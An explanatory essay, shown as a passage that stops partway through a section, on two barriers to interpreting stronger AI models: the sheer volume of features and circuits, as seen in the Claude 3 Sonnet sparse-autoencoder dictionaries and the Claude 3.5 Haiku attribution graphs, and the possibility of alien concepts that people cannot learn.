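# Too Many Features or Alien Concepts: Two Barriers to Interpreting Stronger AI Models

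## Two reasons a model may resist understanding

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms people can follow. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on its training data. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

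Researchers with access to a network can inspect every weight and intermediate result, but they still lack an explanation of how it works. For stronger models, they may be unable to find one for two different reasons. There may be too much to explain, even if each piece makes sense by itself. Or some individual pieces may make no sense to people, however long they study them.

### Features and superposition

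When a network processes an input, each unit (or neuron) in a layer produces a number called its activation. A layer with *d* neurons produces a list of *d* numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of *d* dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents in these numbers and uses. Features often correspond to directions in the space, and the further the point lies along a feature's direction, the more strongly that feature is present. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", which suggests that one direction represents gender. A concept is what a feature stands for, which in this example is gender.

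By that definition, a property that an outsider can read from the activations is not a feature unless the network uses it. Barez and colleagues expect that turning a feature up or down by hand will change the model's behaviour to match.

Language models would be easier to interpret if each neuron represented one feature, but this seems to be rare. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that a network has only thousands of dimensions per layer yet seems to represent millions of concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions.

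Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, offer an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose two neurons must keep track of three colours. Give each colour its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Red and green light together make yellow, and their directions add up to (1/2, √3/2). To read the colours back, we multiply this point's coordinates by the matching coordinates of each colour's direction and add the results. Red scores 1/2, green scores 1/2 and blue scores −1. Setting negative scores to zero, as a common network component called the ReLU does, removes blue and leaves red and green equally strong. Their scores are at half strength because the directions overlap, and this interference is a drawback of the arrangement. The scheme also fails when all three colours appear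 at once, because white adds up to (0, 0), the same point as black. It therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at any one time.

Networks can learn such arrangements without anyone designing them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

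The saving is modest in two dimensions but much larger in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, *d*. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for well-spread directions, a readout like the one above almost always picks out the right features as long as the number active at once stays below the order of *d*/log *n*, where *n* is the total number of features. Because this limit falls only with the logarithm of *n*, the number of features can become very large before the readout suffers. All of these results concern small or idealised networks. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, because neurons can respond to several unrelated things even when features do not outnumber neurons.

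### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

If features share neurons, looking at neurons one by one will not reveal them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to pull them apart. It learns a long list of candidate features, the feature dictionary, each with its own direction *w*, and it must rewrite every activation list *h* from the first network as a sum of a few entries:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*w*₁ + *z*₂*w*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*w*ₘ, with most of the *z* equal to zero

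Training reduces both the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty proportional to the sum of the *z* values, which discourages the use of many entries. In the colour example, the sparse autoencoder would receive only points in the plane, without colour labels. If training succeeded, it would find the three directions and rewrite (1/2, √3/2) as one part red, one part green and no blue. A person or another program attaches the word "red" to an entry afterwards, by looking at which inputs activate it most strongly.

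The entries remain candidates, because some duplicate each other and a narrow entry sometimes absorbs part of a broader one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that anyone who uses the method has already accepted the theory that features are sparse and lie along directions.

A dictionary lists features but doesn't describe how they work together, so researchers also look for circuits, which are sets of connected features that together produce a behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues describe a complete and very small circuit in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, then studied how one model chooses a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. Early in the network, one neuron becomes active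 at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. Later, an attention head (a component that carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, copies the second neuron's value from that position, and so predicts the matching mark.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues tested such circuits by freezing everything else in the model at its average value, which left performance on the task intact, and by removing only the circuit, which badly damaged performance. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a researcher-day on each. The models were also unusually easy to interpret. In ordinary models that predict text equally well, the circuits for the same set of tasks were about 16 times larger.

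### Volume and alien concepts

Those last figures point towards the volume barrier. People may be able to understand each part of a model but not the whole, because it is too large. This can happen in two ways.

A model may have too many features for one person to check. If a dictionary of them had ten million entries and a person could check a hundred a day, reading it would take more than 270 years. But the difficulty is the amount of labour, and readers can divide the entries among themselves, sample them or hand them to software, because nobody needs to keep more than one entry in mind at a time.

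Alternatively, the explanation of a single behaviour may be too long. Its length depends on how many features take part in producing one answer and how many connections join them, and hardly at all on the size of the dictionary. Adding readers helps less here, because someone still has to see that the steps add up. Even a complete dictionary would not remove the problem, since a thousand features, with at most three active at once, already allow about 167 million patterns of activity. Elhage and colleagues rest their hopes on decomposability, where the meaning of one feature does not depend on the values of the others, so that people can reason about a model without holding all of it in their heads. Engineers handle large programs in a similar way, by dividing them into modules with short descriptions. Whether the circuits of large models divide this neatly is an empirical question.

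The other barrier is alien concepts, which nobody can come to understand even with study, tools or a teacher. This barrier doesn't depend on the size of the model's dictionary. A model might have a dictionary of only fifty entries, 49 of which anyone could grasp in a minute, but the last could stand for an alien concept and drive much of the model's behaviour.

A model can have alien features only if the definition of "feature" allows them. Elhage and colleagues considered restricting the word to properties that people understand, but decided against it. They gave the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. If it discovered some important chemical structure, people might well not understand that structure at first. Barez and colleagues allow that a concept need not have any natural human description, but they reserve "feature" for representations of concepts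 that people can interpret. That definition rules out alien features, so the wider one is more useful for this question.

"At first" hides a distinction, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi supply notation for it. Let C_M be the set of concepts a machine uses and C_H the set of concepts people have. Then:

- C_M ∩ C_H holds the shared concepts, such as the double quotation mark in the circuit above.
- C_M \ C_H holds the machine concepts that people lack.
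- C_A, a subset of C_M \ C_H, holds the alien concepts, those that nobody can translate into human terms and that still matter to what the model computes.

Whatever lies in C_M \ C_H but outside C_A is merely unfamiliar. People do not have these concepts now but could learn them with effort. (Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe C_H as the concepts "understandable" to people, which is a little awkward, because a learnable concept is understandable too. For the distinction to work, C_H has to mean people's present stock.)

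One successful lesson is enough to show that a concept was unfamiliar rather than alien. A concept belongs in C_A only if no possible lesson could teach it, and a run of failed lessons is weak evidence of that, since better teaching might have worked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few or no important concepts are alien, but they don't argue for it.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) similarly divides the distinctions a model uses into those that humans can adequately interpret and those they can't, and raises the question of why studies keep finding familiar concepts. This may be because models mostly use familiar concepts, or because the methods mostly search for them. The quotation-mark circuit can't help decide between these explanations, because its discoverers chose the task for its simplicity. A long record of readable features is therefore weaker evidence against alien concepts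 than it seems.

### Both worries in 2019

Both worries date back to at least November 2019, when Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) described Chris Olah's outlook in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people in every area.) Olah then led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*. Hubinger warned that everything in the post was his own interpretation, and Olah commented that it was a "pretty accurate description of my present views".

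According to Hubinger, Olah thought of interpretability as compilation in reverse. A compiler turns readable code into something a machine can run, and interpretability would turn a neural network back into readable code. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which has millions of lines. But it would be faithful to the model, and people could understand it. Olah was optimistic because he thought that networks learn meaningful features, and that researchers could understand them all if they were willing to do the work of inspecting every neuron.

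Not everyone in the comments agreed that the work was feasible. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, noted that Olah's team had since published real findings about the insides of networks, but by inspecting weights and neurons manually, which he did not expect to scale. The amount of work also depends on what "faithful" means. Gabriel Goh, a member of the team who said he could not claim to speak for Olah, proposed that an interpretable network should be able to replace the original with no loss of final accuracy, and he ruled out approximations. This standard is demanding because it allows an account of a model to omit only what makes no difference to accuracy, while a rough account could omit more and stay short.

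Hubinger's post also discusses alien concepts. Olah expected models to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, a trend with both supporting evidence and critics. Past that level, he expected them to move towards "still crisp but now quite alien concepts". A researcher might isolate one of these clearly formed concepts and still not know what it was.

A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, would fall on this scale. In what he called wild speculation, Olah answered that the program must have abstractions that human players lack, but he hoped that people could understand them with effort. He expected such abstractions to be extremely useful once internalised but to take "more and more effort to understand". He had experienced a mild form of this himself when studying ordinary image classifiers taught him more than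 he ever needed to know about telling dog breeds apart. In the stricter vocabulary, these concepts are unfamiliar unless understanding them takes more effort than anyone can supply. The 2019 statement therefore uses "alien" loosely, and it leaves open whether any concept would take so much effort that it belongs in C_A.

### Continuous takeoff

Hubinger suggested that interpretability would still be quite useful to anyone who expects a continuous takeoff, even if it worked only up to human-level AI and not far beyond.

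"Takeoff" is the period in which AI grows from roughly human ability to something far stronger. A takeoff is continuous if capability grows without large sudden jumps, so that each model is only somewhat stronger than the last. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) defines a continuous takeoff as one in which progress roughly matches what one would have predicted from the past, and no single project gets far ahead of everything before it.

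A continuous takeoff can still be fast, although for years many people called it "slow takeoff", because continuity limits the size of the step from one model to the next but sets no minimum on the time between steps. The same essay gives the example of image generators. In 2014 one family of them produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018, through a series of small improvements, it produced nearly photorealistic ones. Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, goes further and weakly expects a smooth takeoff to be quicker in calendar time, because AI would be speeding up AI development throughout, not only near the end.

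Small steps between models make each new model easier to understand, since most of what is in it may already have been in the one before. But a feature dictionary too long to read, a circuit too long to follow and a concept nobody can learn are different obstacles. Which of them do small steps help with?

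## Too many features: the dictionary extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet

The simplest of these obstacles is the length of a feature dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model the company had released that March. Earlier dictionaries came from much smaller models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. It did, and it produced far more features than the team could examine.

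### Three dictionaries for one layer

The team took activations from the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer adds to and passes on. They chose a point halfway through the network, where they expected to find abstract features, and trained three dictionaries on the activations there, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a given token, which is a word or a piece of one. Together the active entries accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so reading them would miss up to 35 per cent.

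Templeton and colleagues called a dictionary entry dead if it was never active over a sample of 10 million tokens. They found that 2 per cent of entries were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live entries. They expected better training to lower these shares. Some entries may also have counted as dead only because they represent something too rare to appear in the sample.

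To judge whether the live entries made sense, the team began with four that looked simple, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model, rated how well a description of each entry fit roughly a thousand texts on which that entry was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations scored well for all four entries, and weak ones less well. The bridge entry, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The team also tested whether the description matched the entry's effect on behaviour. When they held the bridge entry at ten times its usual maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

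A less obvious entry was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. It was also active when the team tried the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not in English prose. Since it also responded to faults such as division by zero, they described it as an entry for errors in code. Turning it up made the model invent an error message for a correct program, while turning it down made the model predict the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault.

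Hand-picked examples can't represent millions of entries, so the team drew 100 entries and 100 neurons at random and had Claude 3 Opus describe each one and predict its activity on new text. On average, the predictions were significantly more accurate for entries than for neurons. This is good evidence that a typical entry is easier to understand than a typical neuron, but it doesn't show that people can understand every entry.

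Suppose they can, and that each entry takes one minute. Reading 34 million entries would take about 567,000 hours, or 283 working years of 2,000 hours each. Skipping the dead ones cuts this to about 100 years. One minute is optimistic, given how many experiments the code-error entry needed, and the dictionary covers only one layer of one model. Even so, 283 readers could finish in a year, but the dictionary has large gaps.

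### Rare concepts

Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. To see what determines whether a concept gets an entry, they took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They then estimated how often each concept's name appears in the kind of text they had trained the dictionaries on.

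A concept's frequency strongly affected whether it got its own dictionary entry, and did so similarly across the categories. In a dictionary with *A* live entries, a concept has a 50% chance of having its own entry when it occurs slightly less often than once in *A* tokens.

| Entries | Dead | Live (approx.) | Even chance of an entry at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | once in 1 million tokens |
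| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. If the sparse autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, the training text would also have to grow roughly in proportion to the number of features.

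A simple model explains why frequent features get dictionary entries first. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, suppose that every feature is either on or off. Each time a feature occurs, it adds 1 to the sparse autoencoder's loss if it has no entry, but only the sparsity penalty, λ, which is less than 1, if it has one. An entry for a feature that occurs with probability *p* therefore reduces the average loss by *p*(1 − λ). With *N* entries, the sparse autoencoder minimizes its loss by giving them to the *N* most frequent features, which leaves rarer features without entries.

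How many concepts the dictionary misses depends on how quickly concepts become rare. Templeton and colleagues speculate that this may be linked to Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item occurs about 1/*n* times as often as the most common one. If concepts follow this law, the millionth most common is ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth, so a dictionary would have to be ten times larger to reach concepts ten times rarer. For as long as the law holds, the concepts in each tenfold step down in frequency together occur in text about as often as those in the step before. The text a model processes will therefore quite often contain some concept missing from the dictionary, even though each missing concept is rare.

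The argument for a long tail of undiscovered features has a weak point, because a concept without its own dictionary entry may not have its own feature in the model. Templeton and colleagues note that entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together would be enough to specify New York City. The model could represent the missing boroughs through a similar combination. The team still took the missing boroughs as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found. That seems likely, although the experiment measured the contents of the dictionaries, not of the model.

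### Whether the count is a fact about the model

The researchers chose the number of entries in each dictionary before training it. A larger dictionary divides old entries into more specific ones, an effect known as feature splitting. This wouldn't happen if entries corresponded one to one with features in the model. The smallest Claude dictionary has one entry for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. The two larger dictionaries also have entries that look new, such as a group about earthquakes with no counterpart near the San Francisco entry in the smallest.

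Splitting does not always follow a boundary that people would recognise. *DECODE* (2026) describes "incoherent splitting", in which two entries might each respond to an arbitrary selection of mathematical terms. Each entry looks sensible on its own, so checking entries one at a time does not expose the problem.

A stricter test is to train the dictionary again with a different seed, the number that determines a sparse autoencoder's random starting weights. The seed should not matter if training uncovers a list of features that was already there. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries differing only in seed. They paired entries across the two dictionaries to make the overall match as close as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical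 directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). For Pythia 160M, a small model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries shared 42 per cent of their entries. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 entries shared 30 per cent.

Some of the unshared entries were readable, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The other dictionary had nothing close to it. Even with nine runs on the small model, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's entries appeared in no other run. Overlap grew with longer training but shrank as dictionaries got larger. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, which makes it a poor basis for counting what the model contains.

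Later work weakens this conclusion but does not overturn it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries on GPT-2, a small language model. About half the entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and roughly a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. With more training, the unstable share fell but levelled off near 8 per cent. Removing stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even four times as many.

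Taken together, however, the unstable entries occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not noise. Because each run divided that region along different axes, there may be no single answer to how many features it contains.

These percentages don't transfer directly to Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues used an older kind of sparse autoencoder, which Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found more stable than the newer kinds behind their headline figures. In the GPT-2 experiments, about 80 per cent of the older kind's entries were stable. But the largest Claude dictionary has about 2,000 times as many entries as the GPT-2 dictionaries, and larger dictionaries tend to be less stable. Good reconstruction doesn't establish that a dictionary is stable either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and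 colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on less data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was already close at 5 million tokens, but only 2 per cent of the entries matched the reference in one of its main tests. At 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

Properties that vary continuously could distort the feature count further. So far, a feature has meant a single direction, but a model may represent the values of such a property as points on a curve or surface, called a manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on points from a circle. Two dimensions are enough to describe a circle, but the dictionaries could keep lowering their training loss by using dozens of entries, each covering a short arc.

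In a large dictionary, using many entries to cover each curved family could crowd out rarer features. Suppose the *i*th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and the loss on a curved family with *n* entries falls as *n*^−β. If β is smaller than α, covering common curved families more finely reduces the loss more than adding rare features does, and the number of distinct features in a dictionary of *N* entries grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with one curved family, which was the most frequent feature. So many of the dictionary's 100 million entries went to that family that it contained only 3 million different features.

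They do not know whether real dictionaries behave like this. When points varied in distance from the centre as well as angle, which may be more realistic, extra entries soon stopped helping. Real activations do seem to contain curved structure, though. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that a dictionary can capture a curved concept with a compact group of entries that covers all of it, or with many entries that each cover a small patch. They recommend looking for groups of entries instead of interpreting each one alone.

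Curvature in a model's activations may also leave part of them unexplained by a dictionary of any size. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 dictionaries covering every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The benefit of a wider dictionary depended on the geometry of the layer's activations. In experiments on artificial surfaces, error fell more slowly with width when the surface had more dimensions, and more curvature left a larger error at the greatest width. The few Gemma layers with enough data to estimate the error that would remain at any width fitted the same pattern.

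The figure of 34 million could therefore be too high or too low as a count of Claude 3 Sonnet's features. Splitting and curved families inflate it, while rare concepts are missing from it. Because of the inflation, the dictionary is easier to read than its size suggests. Eleven entries about San Francisco, for example, are quicker to read as a group than as eleven separate discoveries. Grouping doesn't recover the missing concepts, so they are better evidence for the volume barrier than the figure of 34 million is.

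### Labels written by AI systems

The usual reply is that language models can read the entries instead of people. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) accept in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that people can't inspect millions of entries by hand, and they offer a free software pipeline in which language models write the labels and test them.

*SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a typical procedure. The software collects passages that activate an entry, some where it is most active and others from across its range of activity, and highlights the active words. A language model reads the passages and writes a short description of the entry. Another language model receives the description with 14 new passages, ten random and four that activate the entry, and predicts which ones will activate it. The description's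 score is the share of predictions that are correct.

Automated labelling is cheap compared with human labour. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports labelling 540 entries for about $5 and scoring the labels for another $45. At those prices, labelling all 34 million entries of the largest Claude dictionary would cost roughly $310,000 and scoring the labels a further $2.8 million, which a company that trains commercial language models can afford.

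The quality of the labels is harder to establish. Paulo and Belrose labelled every entry in two of their dictionaries and tested each label on 100 passages that activated the entry and 100 that didn't, so guessing would score about 0.5. The average was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. These scores seem unlikely to result from poor judging by the language model. In *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce splitting, GPT-5-mini agreed with human judges 97.3 per cent of the time, although the correlation between them was lower, at 0.74.

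High scores also need careful interpretation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored tests for 500 GPT-2 entries on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. In each test, a language model sees a passage with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the label. The language models had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838, a measure that gives equal weight to passages that activate the entry and passages that don't. But the software had cropped most of the activating passages so that the strongest activation fell exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered yes whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979.

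Chen had to reconstruct which words carried marks, and in the few cases where this shortcut gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely followed it, so they may well have been using the labels. On ordinary passages without the shortcut, one commercial model's predictions of an entry's activity had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real values when it had the right label, and only 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels. The labels therefore help predict activity, but they leave most of its variation unexplained. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had never learned anything, and found that the entries could still receive high-scoring labels. A convincing label is thus poor evidence that the model uses the entry for anything.

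Even an accurate label may not distinguish its entry from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 entries that experts had labelled by hand using only 235 different labels. Of these entries, 82.1 per cent shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" covered 101 entries, although the experts noted differences among some of them, such as activity mainly in algebra or in scientific writing. On average, knowing the label narrowed the choice to the equivalent of about seven entries. McCann expects machine-written labels to be shared at least as often but did not test any. The most common labels all concern grammar, so labels might overlap less in a more varied collection of entries.

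Larger dictionaries could make labelling harder. *FADE* (2025) suggests that when a dictionary divides concepts more finely, a slightly inaccurate description that would have suited a broad entry may miss a narrow one. In the same experiments, however, more capable models wrote better descriptions on nearly every measure. *SAGE* (2025) replaces the single attempt with an AI agent that proposes several labels, tests them on the sparse autoencoder and revises them. Labelling will probably keep improving, with somewhat more computation per entry.

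### A labelled list that nobody has read

Even if every label were correct, somebody would still have to read them or decide which ones to read. The experts' labels in McCann's data average three words, so 34 million of them would total about 100 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 6,800 hours to read them, or a little over three working years. A small team could do it, but they would keep finding the label "plural nouns" on different features and couldn't tell those features apart. Labels long enough to distinguish them might need thirty words each, which would take one person 34 working years to read.

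Searching the list avoids most of this work. Templeton and colleagues found the code-error entry by looking at what was active in programming text, and they looked for boroughs because they already knew that London has them. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) argue that the main bottleneck has moved from learning features to discovering them, because search serves people who already have a question. Their tool arranges labels on a map, with broad groups that open into smaller ones. They tried it on 36,864 machine-labelled entries from a small model and found a rare entry for dashes and list markers inside a cluster about punctuation. The tool groups entries by the wording of their labels, so any errors in the labels carry over to the map.

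An AI system could also read the whole list and report whatever seems important, if people had grounds to trust its choice. But they would still depend on the labels. A label may score low because it was written carelessly, because the entry divides the activations at an arbitrary place, or because people have no words for the feature's concept. The score doesn't distinguish between these causes, so an alien concept could have an ordinary label and go unnoticed among millions of other entries that nobody has checked.

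## Explanations too long to follow: circuits traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Even with an accurate label for every feature, a person couldn't explain why the model gave a particular answer without knowing how the features act on one another. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on tracing these interactions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released the previous October. The researchers found many features they could interpret, but they gained a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

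### From a prompt to a graph

Haiku is built mainly from attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each token. Because single neurons in the MLP layers are hard to interpret, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to do the same work as these layers with interpretable features. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it is given. The transcoder's features can therefore replace the layer's neurons.

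"Cross-layer" means that a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W_{1→ℓ} a₁ + W_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + W_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

where a₁ lists the activity of the features that read from layer 1, and W_{1→ℓ} holds their contributions to layer ℓ. This shortens explanations, because a single feature can replace a run of near-identical features in successive layers. In one comparison, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, against 3.7 when each layer had its own separate transcoder. But the shorter path may be less accurate. On a prompt about capital cities, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version hid this exchange, which may really take place in the model.

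The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced the MLP layers of a smaller, 18-layer research model with a transcoder. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time on a set of prompts that excluded the easiest predictions.

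To study a particular prompt, they correct the substitute so that it gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Wherever the two differ, they add the difference as an error term. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from the others. The error terms have no label or known cause, so the explanation stops wherever it reaches one.

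The researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. The strength of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight that stays fixed for the prompt. For example, a feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to the next feature contributes 1.5 to it. A feature becomes active if the sum of the contributions reaching it passes a threshold.

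Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so software prunes it. It calculates each node's influence on the answer by multiplying the shares along each path from the node to the answer, then adding the results. For example, if a feature for Dallas supplies 40 per cent of the input to a feature for Texas, which supplies 30 per cent of the input to the answer, that path contributes 12 per cent. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the total influence, then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and 499 in 500 edges.

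The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which Ameisen and colleagues consider too much to interpret at once. Harder pruning makes the graph smaller but leaves out more of the computation. They pruned the graph for one short prompt about an acronym to four sizes and gave each version a completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from the remaining features. The score was 0.58 with 27 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.87 with 236.

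The last step is to group nodes by hand. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers merged the features into one "supernode". They tried to automate this step, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

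Lindsey and colleagues prompted Haiku with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it output "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

After pruning and grouping, the graph showed two chains that meet at the answer. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which promoted a group that makes the model say "Austin". In the other, features for the word "capital" activated a group that makes the model name some capital, and this group also promoted "Austin". The Dallas features also had direct connections to the Austin ones, and the model seemed to use both this shortcut and the two-step route.

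All of this described the substitute, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. They fixed their labels and groups first, then pushed the activity of one group at a time below zero and measured the effect on the others:

- Suppressing Dallas weakened Texas and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". The model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected Texas.
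- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California. Swaps also worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

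Every part of this account is intelligible, but it fits in a few sentences only because the researchers left things out. One of the features in the Texas group responds to law and government in Texas, and the legal part of its meaning has no obvious use here. Another feature, in a late layer, makes the model less likely to say "Austin" where that word is likely to come next. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate confidence, but don't know exactly what the features do or why they are so common. The account also leaves out how much each route contributes and what would happen on a slightly different prompt.

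### What the diagrams leave out

The researchers did not measure how much of the behaviour their final diagrams account for, because they deliberately left out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that indicate a prompt is about mathematics. In many of the tests, they had to push features well below zero to change the answer, which they suspect is because the features capture only part of the mechanism. When they made the same change to the substitute model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers.

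Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is the massive complexity behind even simple answers. They say a faithful description seems to require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". This is the second form of the volume barrier, in which a single explanation is too long to follow.

The success rate of one in four is weaker evidence for that barrier than it looks. Lindsey and colleagues say the rate is hard to quantify precisely, and many of the failures had nothing to do with length. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model drew on one token rather than another. When Haiku picked option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed only that features active on the "B" in the list led it to answer "B". The graph didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, because that information was in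 the attention patterns. In another case, a request for malware had scrambled spelling, and almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. Better tools could turn some of these failures into successes, or into graphs that are complete but too long to follow.

Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained person can find the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and the overall picture in an hour or two, though testing can take longer. But each graph covers the choice of one token after one prompt, and the model may use different features on a different prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

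An explanation that covers many prompts at once is therefore longer. Even in the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent in adding two-digit numbers. Most of the connections among them made sense, because the researchers considered only features active on such sums. Connections are much harder to interpret across all text, because many of the strongest ones link features that are never active together. Those connections have no effect on what the model does.

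### Can a complex system have a short explanation?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is misguided because neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through countless weak connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following individual molecules, and drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over another. They see no reason to assume that an AI system's reasoning follows steps that people could grasp.

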